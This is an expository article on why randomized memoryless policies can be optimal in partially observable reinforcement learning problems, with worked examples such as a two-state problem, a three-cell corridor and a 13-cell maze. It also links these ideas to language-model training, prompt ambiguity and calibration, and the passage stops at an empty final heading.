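# When random behaviour is optimal because inputs look alike, and what reward maximization does to it

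## Indistinguishable situations, policies and reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high reward. An agent that observes everything relevant to its decision never needs to act at random. But when two situations look the same and call for different actions, an agent without memory may do best by choosing between those actions at random. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and a prompt can have two meanings. What earns reward largely determines whether the model should then vary its answers, commit to one, or say that the question is unclear.

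### A robot in two corridors

A delivery robot works in an office building with an east corridor and a west corridor. Both have grey carpet, white walls and a door at each end. The mail room is on the left in the east corridor and on the right in the west corridor. The robot's camera produces the same image in both.

The *state* is the true situation, here the corridor the robot is standing in. The *observation* is the information the robot receives, here the camera image. The *action* is a turn to the left or the right. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here 1 for arriving at the mail room and 0 for anything else. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input. "Always turn left at this image" is a deterministic policy, and "turn left 70% of the time" is a stochastic one. Both are memoryless because they use only the current image. A robot that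 remembered its route could tell the two corridors apart by which lift it came out of.

*Expected reward* is the average reward a policy earns, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose 60% of deliveries start in the east corridor and the robot turns left 70% of the time. Its expected reward on a single turn is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

In the many tasks that take more than one step, it matters when the reward arrives. *Discounting* multiplies a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, reaching the mail room at once is worth 1, and reaching it three steps later is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. A robot that takes a wrong turn, backs out and tries again still earns a reward, but a smaller one.

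When the observation always reveals the state, the problem is a Markov decision process. Otherwise, it is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) contrasts the two. Every fully observed process with finitely many states has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, so a random policy can match it but not beat it. In a POMDP, this guarantee fails for agents without memory. An observation that can come from several states is called an *aliased input*, and a memoryless deterministic policy must take the same action in all of them. If that action is wrong in one state and the agent keeps returning to that state, it repeats the mistake forever, whereas a random choice eventually gets it out.

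The other remedy is memory. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot with an unreliable obstacle sensor that keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every reading. Beliefs contain all the useful information in the history, but using them can take a lot of computation. No algorithm can compute optimal policies for POMDPs in general, and even finding the best memoryless random policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently on large problems. Acting randomly can make up for some of the memory that a memoryless policy lacks.

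### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore maps each prompt to a distribution over responses, which makes it a policy in the sense above.

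Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual training setup, in which the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. The episode ends after that one action, so there is nothing to discount. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same setup. Here the policy sees the whole state, so some optimal policy always gives the same response to the same prompt.

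But the prompt does not always show what the user means. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Two users can type this same question and want different names, so the prompt is an aliased input, like the corridor image.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) models this as a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's intent, the observation is the latest message and the conversation so far, the action is the response, and the reward depends on the answer the user wanted. *IntentRL* (2026) uses nearly the same mapping for a research assistant whose actions are clarifying questions. The conversation history serves as memory, so if the user mentioned the 2016 film two messages ago, the question about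 the snake is no longer ambiguous.

A model can have the full conversation history and still use it poorly. Tack and colleagues turned single questions into conversations of up to seven user messages, in which the simulated user revealed details gradually, corrected some of them and switched tasks. On grade-school mathematics, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. By the last message the conversation contained everything needed for the answer, so this drop reflects poor tracking, not an aliased input.

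Unlike the robot, which can return to the same corridor and try again, the model gets only one try when a person asks a single question, reads the answer and leaves.

### Training for reward

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers usually teach it to follow instructions by having it imitate example responses, and then fine-tune it to maximize reward.

*Preference training*, usually known as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), starts with people comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, that scores each response. As Lambert explains, the standard version assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A scores one point higher, its chance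 is about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. To fit the reward model, developers adjust the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer raises the probability of responses that score well.

*Verifiable-reward training*, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a check. Lambert's example asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of tests. Training samples several answers to each question, moves the model towards the correct ones, and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of passes over the same questions. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward on a prompt is the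 probability that the response passes the check. The reward therefore depends on the answer key. If the key for the Jungle Book question lists only Sterling Holloway, then the answer Scarlett Johansson earns 0, whatever the user had in mind.

Both kinds of training can include a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model's output distribution from moving away from that of a reference model. The reference may be the base model, though Lambert notes that it is most often the version already trained on instructions. The objective becomes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the sum, over all responses, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. If the reference model splits evenly between Holloway and Johansson, a tuned model that also splits evenly has a divergence of 0, one that moves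 to 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.37, and one that always gives the same name has a divergence of about 0.69. The penalty therefore discourages the model from abandoning one of the answers, but only by a finite amount. Most preference training still uses it as of 2026, according to Lambert, while many developers of reasoning models have dropped it to let training explore more freely. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

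### Three measures of uncertainty

People call a model "uncertain" when its answers vary, when it gives its answer a low probability, or when it writes "I'm not sure", but these don't always occur together.

A user can see variation across samples by asking the same question many times. A model that gives Johansson a probability of 70% and Holloway 30% will name Johansson in about 70 of 100 fresh conversations. "Johansson" and "It was Scarlett Johansson" are the same answer, so any measure of this variation has to count them together. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that exact text matching would make a model look less consistent than it is.

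The probability assigned to an answer is a property of the distribution, whether or not anyone draws a sample. It is closely related to how often the answer appears, but a change of settings can make the two differ. If the operator has the software pick the most probable token every time, all 100 conversations will name Johansson, even though the underlying probabilities are still 70 and 30.

This probability also depends heavily on the text before the answer, so it is well defined only when that context is specified. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer. After a bare question, the models gave the tokens of their answers an average probability score of 0.149. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best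 guess and a probability, the average was 0.732.

*Stated confidence* is what the model writes about how sure it is, such as "I am 90% sure". Training can change this like any other wording, and the stated number need not match the distribution that produced it. The model with the 70–30 split could write "95% sure" after either name.

Researchers have not settled which measure best separates right answers from wrong ones, and results differ with the setup. A common test is the AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect measure scores 100%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, stated confidence from one response scored 71.3 and agreement between two samples scored 70.5. Combining stated confidence across eight samples raised its score to 81.4. However,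 *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which agreement was often the better measure. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing only the preceding text clearly changed whether stated confidence or token probability did better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Longer tasks look harder still. In runs of up to 50 steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

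### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

A model's answers to a prompt can vary because of *ambiguity*, where the prompt has several meanings and the model may have learned the right answer to each, or *lack of knowledge*, where the prompt has one right answer that the model has not learned. The question "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" is unambiguous, but a model that has never learned the answer may still split evenly between two names. Its samples will then look just like those of a model that has learned the right answers and is given the ambiguous question.

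The technical literature usually classes ambiguity as *aleatoric* uncertainty, which belongs to the situation, and lack of knowledge as *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Badings and colleagues call the aleatoric kind irreducible, but a model can reduce the ambiguity of a prompt by asking the user which film they meant, even though more training on film history would not reveal it.

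The usual measures do not distinguish the two causes. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can know the answer and still produce several valid responses because the question is ambiguous. Disagreement among samples is therefore an unreliable warning of error. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a proof that such disagreement is guaranteed to track lack of knowledge only when there is no ambiguity, and tests in which its performance fell to near chance on ambiguous questions.

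The opposite error is to treat steady answers as strong evidence that a question is clear. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, even though the question is ambiguous. Tang and colleagues therefore count a question's correct answers separately from those a given model can produce. To estimate the second number, they prompt the model to list every plausible answer and write a clarified question for each, then keep the answers it reliably repeats when given the clarified question. Larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

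### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. It applies to stated confidence, token probability or agreement across samples, as long as the measure runs from 0 to 1.

The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, multiply it by the bin's share of all answers, and add up the results. Here are 100 made-up answers that fall into three bins:

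| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12, mostly from overconfidence in the top bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that weighting bins by share stops a nearly empty bin from counting as much as a full one. By comparison, the stated confidence of Kim and Kang's models had an average ECE of 0.433, which is very poor. Those models are small, however, and the figure does not carry over to the strongest current ones.

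A low ECE can mislead. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If half the answers in a bin have 82% confidence and 92% accuracy, and the other half have 88% confidence and 78% accuracy, both averages are 85% and the bin's gap is zero. The number of bins also affects the result. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can score deceptively well. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the mistakes.

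The formula does not settle what counts as correct when a prompt is ambiguous. Suppose half the people who ask about the snake mean the 1967 film, and a model answers "Sterling Holloway, 50% sure". That confidence is calibrated if the grader accepts only the answer for the film each user had in mind. But if the grader accepts the right answer for either film, the model's answer is always correct, and 50% is underconfident.

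## Two states that look the same: the 1994 example

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan worked out how much a memoryless agent can gain by acting at random in a problem with two states.

### The problem

An agent is in state 1a or state 1b and can take action A or action B. Both states produce the same observation, so the agent cannot see which one it is in. It receives a reward of R for moving to the other state and −R for staying.

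| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | A | 1a | −R |
| 1a | B | 1b | R |
| 1b | A | 1a | R |
| 1b | B | 1b | −R |

Action A always leads to 1a and action B always leads to 1b, so after the first step the hidden state depends only on the agent's last action. The agent earns R when it switches actions and −R when it repeats one.

The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, discounted by γ per step. A reward of R at every step adds up to R + γR + γ²R + …, which equals R/(1−γ). If those rewards start one step late, they add up to γR/(1−γ).

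### Four policies and their returns

An agent that can see the state takes B in 1a and A in 1b. It earns R at every step, so its return is R/(1−γ).

A memoryless deterministic agent must either always take A or always take B. Suppose it always takes A. If it starts in 1b, the first step gives a reward of R and moves it to 1a, where A keeps it in place and gives a reward of −R at every later step. Its return is R − γR/(1−γ). If it starts in 1a, it receives −R at every step, for a lower return of −R/(1−γ).

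A memoryless agent can also toss a fair coin at every step. In either state it has a 50% chance of switching, so its expected reward is 0 at every step and its return is 0.

The last policy alternates A, B, A, B. At worst, the first action leaves the agent where it is and gives a reward of −R. Every later action moves it to the other state and gives R, so the return is −R + γR/(1−γ). If the first action also moves the agent, the return is R/(1−γ).

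With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the results are:

| Policy | Return | Value | Long-run average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | R/(1−γ) | 10 | 1 |
| Alternates, at worst | −R + γR/(1−γ) | 8 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, at best | R − γR/(1−γ) | −8 | −1 |

A biased coin does worse in the long run. If the agent takes A with probability p, its long-run average reward is −R(1−2p)², which is zero at p = ½ and negative otherwise. With discounting, the starting state matters slightly. An agent that always starts in 1b does best by taking A about 53% of the time, because A is the right first move, but this raises its return only from 0 to about 0.03.

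The benefit of randomness also depends on how much future rewards count. The coin's return exceeds that of the best deterministic case by R(2γ−1)/(1−γ), which is positive only when γ is above ½. At γ = 0.4, an agent that starts in 1b and always takes A gets a return of about 0.33, compared with the coin's 0. At γ = 0, only one decision counts, and the coin cannot beat the better of the two actions.

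### What follows from the example

Singh and colleagues draw four conclusions from this problem and a fifth from a slightly larger one:

1. Hiding the difference between two states can cost an arbitrarily large amount. The deterministic memoryless agent falls 18 short of the agent that sees the state, and raising R widens the gap without limit. Raising R only changes the units, though, so the sign of the return is more informative than its size. One confusion between two states turns a large gain into a large loss, so performance need not degrade gracefully as information goes missing.
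2. The best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, here 0 against −8. An algorithm that searches only deterministic policies can therefore miss a much better policy.
3. The best random memoryless policy can still be arbitrarily worse than the best policy for an agent that sees the state, here 0 against 10. Randomness limits the damage but does not restore the missing information.
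4. The best policy may change from step to step, as alternation does. It returns at least 8, while the coin returns 0.
5. No single memoryless policy need be best for every observation at once. The example has four states and three observations, and the agent has a choice at only one of them. Making action A more likely there raises the expected return from one observation and lowers it from another.

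The delivery robot illustrates the fifth conclusion. Suppose it reaches the east corridor from a red lift and the west corridor from a blue lift, but forgets which lift it took once in the corridor. Turning left more often raises the expected return from the red lift and lowers it from the blue one. This conflict cannot arise when the agent always sees the state, because one policy is then best from every state.

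Calling a memoryless policy "optimal" therefore requires choosing what to maximize. Singh and colleagues recommend the average reward per step, which does not depend on where the agent starts. They prove that if each observation's discounted value is weighted by how often the policy leads to it, the total equals the average reward divided by 1−γ, so maximizing one maximizes the other. They call their definition "somewhat arbitrary", since the only reason to leave out policies that change over time is to save computation.

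### Why memory makes randomness unnecessary

Alternating does better than tossing a coin because it uses memory. The agent has to remember its last action, or at least whether the current step is odd or even. Its last action reveals the hidden state, so from the second step on it does as well as an agent that can observe the state directly. The coin-tossing agent's last action also reveals the state, but that agent doesn't remember it.

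An agent with *perfect recall* remembers everything it has observed and done. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain why such an agent loses nothing by being deterministic. If it picks a deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it throughout, its expected return is a weighted average of the returns of the policies it could have picked, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Kuhn's theorem, a result from game theory, shows that with perfect recall, randomizing at every step is equivalent to some random pick at the start. It therefore cannot beat the best deterministic policy either.

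This equivalence does not hold without memory. In the two-state problem, the hat contains only "always A" and "always B". From either starting state, one returns −8 and the other −10, so a single fair draw averages −9. A fresh toss at every step averages 0 because it can produce sequences such as A, B, B, A, which neither policy can.

Sinha and Mahajan prove that when an agent with limited memory may use a different rule at each step, deterministic rules do as well as random ones. Randomness can help only when the agent lacks information and must also use the same rule every time. Even then, the best mixture need not be even. In their three-state example, where the agent observes nothing useful, the best fixed policy at γ = 0.9 takes one of the two actions about 39% of the time. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) includes the same example and develops an alternative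 to randomizing, in which the agent learns a repeating cycle of rules, with a cycle of length two being enough to represent alternation.

### What Q-learning learns

*Q-learning* is a standard algorithm that keeps a table with a value for each action in each state. The value, Q, estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, the algorithm moves the value of the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest value in the next state. If the agent sees the state and keeps trying every action in every state, the values become correct, whatever policy it explores with.

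When states look alike, the table has only one row for each observation. Singh and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges if the agent explores with a fixed random policy. The limit is the solution of

Q(X, a) = Σₛ P(s | X, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_X′ P(X′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(X′, a′)]

Here X is the observation, s is a hidden state that produces it, a is the action, and X′ is the next observation. The formula averages over the hidden states, weighting each by how often the exploring agent is in it. In effect, Q-learning solves an imaginary problem in which the observation is the whole state.

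Suppose the agent explores the two-state problem by taking A 70% of the time. It then spends 70% of its time in 1a, where A gives a reward of −1 and B gives +1. A's average reward is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, and B's is 0.4. The next observation is always the same, so the values converge to Q(B) = 0.4/(1−0.9) = 4 and Q(A) = −0.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.2. The learned policy is to take B every time, with a predicted return of 4. Its actual return is −8 at best, because B's average reward was positive only when the agent usually took A beforehand.

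If the agent explores mostly with B instead, Q-learning learns to choose A. Sinha and Mahajan point out that the result depends on the exploration policy, which does not happen when the agent sees the state. Kara and Yüksel (2023) extended the convergence result to a much broader class of problems in which the observation does not capture the whole state. But convergence only means that the values settle, and in this example the values they settle at produce a bad policy.

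Ordinary Q-learning never outputs the coin-tossing policy, however much it explores. If the agent explores with A and B equally often, both values converge to 0, which is the correct return for the coin-tossing policy. But the algorithm then picks an action with the highest value and takes it every time, so the agent always takes A or always takes B, and the return drops to −8 or worse.

In practice, an agent usually explores by taking its current best action most of the time and another action occasionally. Its behaviour then changes as its value estimates change, and learning may never settle. In the two-state problem, taking either action more often makes the other look better. *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) proves that Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the next action actually taken, can fail to settle. In the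 paper's example, as in the two-state problem, a mixture of two actions earns more reward than repeating either one, and Sarsa alternates forever between the best and worst deterministic policies.

### Errors from looking one step ahead

*One-step temporal-difference learning*, or TD(0), estimates the value of a fixed policy instead of searching for a better one. It moves its estimate for each observation towards the next reward plus γ times its estimate for the next observation. With aliased inputs, it also converges to the values of an imaginary problem in which the observation is the whole state.

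Singh and colleagues give an example with two distinguishable observations. Each leads, without reward, to a different hidden state. The two hidden states look the same, but one is followed by a reward of 2 and the other by no reward. TD(0) assigns the two earlier observations the same value because both lead to the same next observation. Adding up the rewards that follow each one would show the difference.

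This error can ruin learning even when the best policy is deterministic and needs no memory. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, introduced the term *perceptual aliasing* and tested Q-learning on a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end. Moving right is always best. They made two states three steps apart look the same and started the agent with the best policy. The two states shared one value, which was too high for the state farther from the goal and too low for the nearer one. An agent between them could then rate going back above going on, and learning moved away from the best policy.

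One proposed remedy is to make action probabilities change gradually as the agent's value estimates change. Perkins and Precup explain in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* that when an agent always favours the action with the highest estimated value, a tiny change in its estimates can completely change its behaviour. They cite a proof by Perkins and Pendrith that Q-learning and Sarsa have at least one stable point if action probabilities vary continuously with the values. In the two-state problem, the fair coin is such a point, since equal values lead to equal probabilities, which keep the values equal. The proof does not guarantee that learning reaches that point.

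Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) proved in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* that Q-learning with a fixed exploration policy also converges when the objective includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability across actions. The resulting policy is usually random, which they call a big advantage over ordinary Q-learning. But its randomness depends partly on the strength of the bonus, and it may not be the best mixture. In the two-state problem with A explored 70% of the time, the policy learned with a bonus of weight 1 takes B 69% of the time and earns an average reward of −0.14. With a weight of 0.2, it takes B 98% of the time and earns an average of −0.93.

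### Learning to randomize

In 1995, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proposed an algorithm that searches random memoryless policies directly. It repeats two steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy and records the rewards that come after each action at each observation. It compares them with the policy's average reward, which shows whether an action leads to more or less than usual. Because this uses the rewards that actually follow, it avoids the error in TD(0).
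2. The agent slightly raises the probability of the actions that did better than the policy's average at that observation.

The changes must be small because each one alters how often the agent is in each hidden state, which alters the values it has just measured. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that this side effect shrinks with the square of the step size, while the gain shrinks in proportion to the step size. A small enough step therefore raises the average reward whenever some action does better than the policy's average. The algorithm stops at a local maximum, where no small change of this kind helps, although a very different policy may be better. Like policy-gradient methods, it adjusts action probabilities in the direction that raises reward.

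In the two-state problem, an agent that takes A 10% of the time has an average reward of −0.64. Raising that probability by one percentage point improves the average by about 0.03, and the average keeps rising until the probability reaches 50%. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (1998), Williams and Singh ran a modified version of the algorithm from this starting point for 50,000 steps, and the probability of taking A approached 50%.

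They also tried larger problems. In one, the agent sent each arriving job to one of three servers and could see the type of job but not how busy the servers were. The learned random policy placed 95% of jobs, compared with 87% for the best deterministic policy. In a small grid world where the agent could sense little more than the walls to its east and west, the random policy earned 0.047 per step and the best deterministic memoryless policy earned 0.024. An earlier algorithm that used memory had earned 0.12.

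## A corridor and a maze: how much randomness is needed

In the two-state problem, flipping a fair coin was the best memoryless policy because the two states mirrored each other. Most problems lack this symmetry, so their best action probabilities are unequal and have to be calculated. A three-cell corridor is small enough to solve by hand, and a 13-cell maze shows how much randomness a larger problem can require.

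### Three cells that look the same

*Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook (2018), describes a corridor of three cells with a goal just past the right-hand end. The agent starts in the leftmost cell and can choose "right" or "left". Every step gives a reward of −1, so the return is minus the number of steps. In the middle cell, "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. In the leftmost cell, "left" does nothing. All three cells look identical to the agent, so a memoryless policy is defined by a single number p, the probability of choosing "right".

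An agent that always chooses "right" moves back and forth between the leftmost and middle cells forever, and one that always chooses "left" never leaves the leftmost cell. An agent that can count its steps can reach the goal in three: right, left, right.

Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the expected returns from the leftmost, middle and rightmost cells. Each equals the cost of one step plus the expected return from wherever that step leads:

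v₁ = −1 + p v₂ + (1−p) v₁

v₂ = −1 + p v₁ + (1−p) v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1−p) v₂

The equation for v₁ rearranges to v₁ = v₂ − 1/p. Substituting this and the expression for v₃ into the equation for v₂ gives v₂ = −(3−p)/(p(1−p)). The return from the start is therefore

v(p) = v₁ = −2(2−p) / (p(1−p))

The derivative is zero when p² − 4p + 2 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The return there is −(6 + 4√2), or about −11.7.

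| Probability of "right" | Expected steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82.1 |
| 0.50 | 12.0 |
| 0.59 | 11.7 |
| 0.67 | 12.0 |
| 0.95 | 44.2 |

The top and bottom rows are the two policies available to a Q-learning agent that explores by acting at random 10% of the time. The agent reaches the goal only because it explores, so the expected number of steps grows without limit as its exploration shrinks to zero.

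"Right" is the correct choice in two of the three cells, but choosing it two-thirds of the time is no better than tossing a fair coin. A wrong choice in the leftmost cell wastes one step, while a wrong choice in the middle cell also sends the agent back. The agent should therefore choose "left" more than a third of the time. The exact probabilities matter little here, because a fair coin averages only about a third of a step more than the best policy. A nearly deterministic policy takes several times as many steps.

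### How maximizing reward can produce randomness

REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, is one of the simplest policy-gradient methods. In the corridor, it can store the policy as one number h, the strength of the preference for "right", with p = 1/(1 + e^−h). The agent walks to the goal using its current policy and then updates h once for every action it took:

h ← h + α G × (slope of ln π(a) with respect to h)

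Here π(a) is the probability of the action taken, G is the return from that step to the end of the walk, and α is a small step size. The slope is 1−p if the action was "right" and −p if it was "left". A high return makes the action more likely, and a low return makes it less likely. Taking the logarithm divides each update by the action's probability, so an action does not become more likely merely because the agent takes it often.

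The updates from a single walk can move p in the wrong direction. Suppose p = ½ and the agent happens to take the shortest route: right, left, right. The returns from its three steps are −3, −2 and −1, and the updates add up to −α. This makes "right" less likely, although the best p is above ½. The average over many walks is still correct, at +2α, because long walks have large negative returns and so cause larger updates.

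Subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average return, reduces this noise without changing the average update. With a baseline of −12, the same perfect walk changes h by +5α. Sutton and Barto explain that the baseline can be any quantity that does not depend on the action.

On average, an update lowers p when it is above 0.59 and raises it when it is below. At p = 0.95, for example, lowering p by one percentage point shortens the expected walk from 44.2 steps to 37.6. Sutton and Barto ran REINFORCE on the corridor 100 times for 1,000 walks each, and with a good step size the average return approached the best possible value of −11.7.

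This algorithm settles on a mixture of actions because the mixture reaches the goal sooner, not because randomness itself is rewarded. In a problem where a deterministic policy is best, the same updates keep increasing the preference for the best action, and that action's probability approaches 1.

### A maze where every deterministic policy loops

Montúfar and colleagues give a larger example, a maze of 13 cells. The agent can move north, east, south or west. Entering cell 5, 11 or 13 sends it back to cell 1, and only cell 13 gives a reward. An agent that knew the map and its own position could follow a deterministic route to cell 13. But this agent senses only its immediate surroundings, and cells 3 and 9 look the same. If it always takes the same action in those cells, it loops and never reaches the reward. The best memoryless policy chooses between east and west at random there.

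The maze produces ten different observations. A policy could in principle mix all four actions at every one of them. Since the four probabilities must add up to 1, each observation leaves three of them free, for 30 free numbers in total. Montúfar and colleagues prove that the agent never needs so much freedom. In any POMDP with finitely many states, observations and actions, some optimal memoryless policy has at most

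|U| × (|A| − 1)

degrees of randomness, where |U| is the number of ambiguous observations and |A| is the number of actions. The degrees of randomness at an observation are the number of actions that have a positive probability there, minus one. A deterministic policy has zero. In the maze, two observations are ambiguous and there are four actions, so the bound is 2 × 3 = 6. In the corridor it is 1 × 1 = 1.

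The bound does not depend on the rewards. It is zero when no observation is ambiguous, which agrees with the known result that an agent that sees the state can act deterministically.

### Why randomness is confined to ambiguous observations

The proof is geometric and uses the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. The agent's average reward is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is a linear function of the shares.

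When the agent sees the state, the shares it can achieve form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, such as a cube. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, just as the highest point of a tilted cube is a corner. Here, the corners correspond to deterministic policies.

Ambiguity adds the constraint that the agent must use the same action probabilities in all states that look alike. Those probabilities are ratios of shares, so the constraint is not linear and the achievable set becomes curved. The highest point of a curved set can lie away from its corners. In the two-state problem, the set is a curve with a deterministic policy at each end and the fair coin at its highest point between them.

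Montúfar and colleagues cut the curved set into flat-sided slices. Each slice fixes the action probabilities at the ambiguous observations and lets the rest vary. The best point of a slice is one of its corners, where the agent acts deterministically at every unambiguous observation. The best policy overall is a corner of some slice, so it needs randomness only at ambiguous observations. A policy has at most |A| − 1 free probabilities at each ambiguous observation, which gives the bound.

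Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, tightened this result. If at most k hidden states can produce an observation, an optimal policy needs to mix at most k actions for that observation. Each of these states imposes one condition, that changing the policy must not lower the return from that state. With k conditions, we can always move the probability onto k or fewer actions without violating any of them.

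In the maze, eight of the ten observations each occur in only one cell. Of the other five cells, two share the ninth observation and three share the tenth. The agent needs at most two actions at the ninth and three at the tenth, which makes 1 + 2 = 3 degrees of randomness instead of 6.

Knowing the limit can speed up learning. Montúfar and colleagues trained agents on the maze with five families of policies, which had between 2 and 30 adjustable parameters. The two smallest families were too restricted to learn a good policy. The other three could represent a nearly optimal policy, and the smallest of them, with 23 parameters, learned best. The experiment used only one maze and five repetitions, but it is plausible that having fewer parameters helped by leaving less to explore and making learning less sensitive to noise.

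### When the limit is reached

Some problems need all the randomness that the bound allows. Montúfar and colleagues describe a chain of states that all look the same to the agent. Each state has a different action that moves the agent one step forward, and every other action returns it to the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the chain, then starts again. It can't reach the end if it leaves out any of these actions, so it must choose randomly among all of them.

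| Number of actions | Best probabilities, from the first step to the last | Average reward per step | If the agent sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 41%, 59% | 0.146 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 27%, 35%, 38% | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 21%, 25%, 27%, 27% | 0.003 | 0.2 |

Later steps get more probability because a mistake there loses more progress. With two actions, the best probabilities are the same as in the corridor, since both problems require maximizing p(1−p)/(2−p).

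The table also shows how quickly randomness stops being a good substitute for information. With four actions, an agent that sees the state earns more than 60 times as much as an agent using the best mixture, because the second agent has to guess correctly four times in a row.

### Policies that look best only locally

REINFORCE can stop at a local maximum, as can the 1995 algorithm of Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) explains how this risk grows with ambiguity.

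They prove that the expected discounted reward is always a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The corridor's formula, though undiscounted, has this form too. If only the probabilities at one observation vary, the degree of the polynomials is at most the number of hidden states that can produce that observation. Only one hidden state can produce an unambiguous observation, so the ratio has the form (a + bp)/(c + dp) as the agent shifts probability p from one action to another. As p increases, this ratio always rises, always falls or stays constant. Its maximum is therefore at p = 0 or p = 1, which gives a simpler proof that randomness is unnecessary at unambiguous observations.

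When several states look alike, the degree is higher and the reward can rise and fall more than once. Müller and Montúfar construct a problem with three indistinguishable states and two actions. From one of the starting states, the reward has a separate peak at each of the two deterministic policies. A gradient method will therefore converge to one of these policies, depending on where it begins.

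They also limit the number of such stopping points. For an agent with two actions and no useful observations, there are generally at most as many flat points between p = 0 and p = 1 as there are states. The two deterministic policies can add two more stopping points.

The same analysis turns the search into a standard optimization problem with a linear objective and polynomial constraints. In *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, Müller and Montúfar (2022) tested this approach on mazes and found it efficient and sometimes more stable than existing methods.

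### A safe action that is best in neither state

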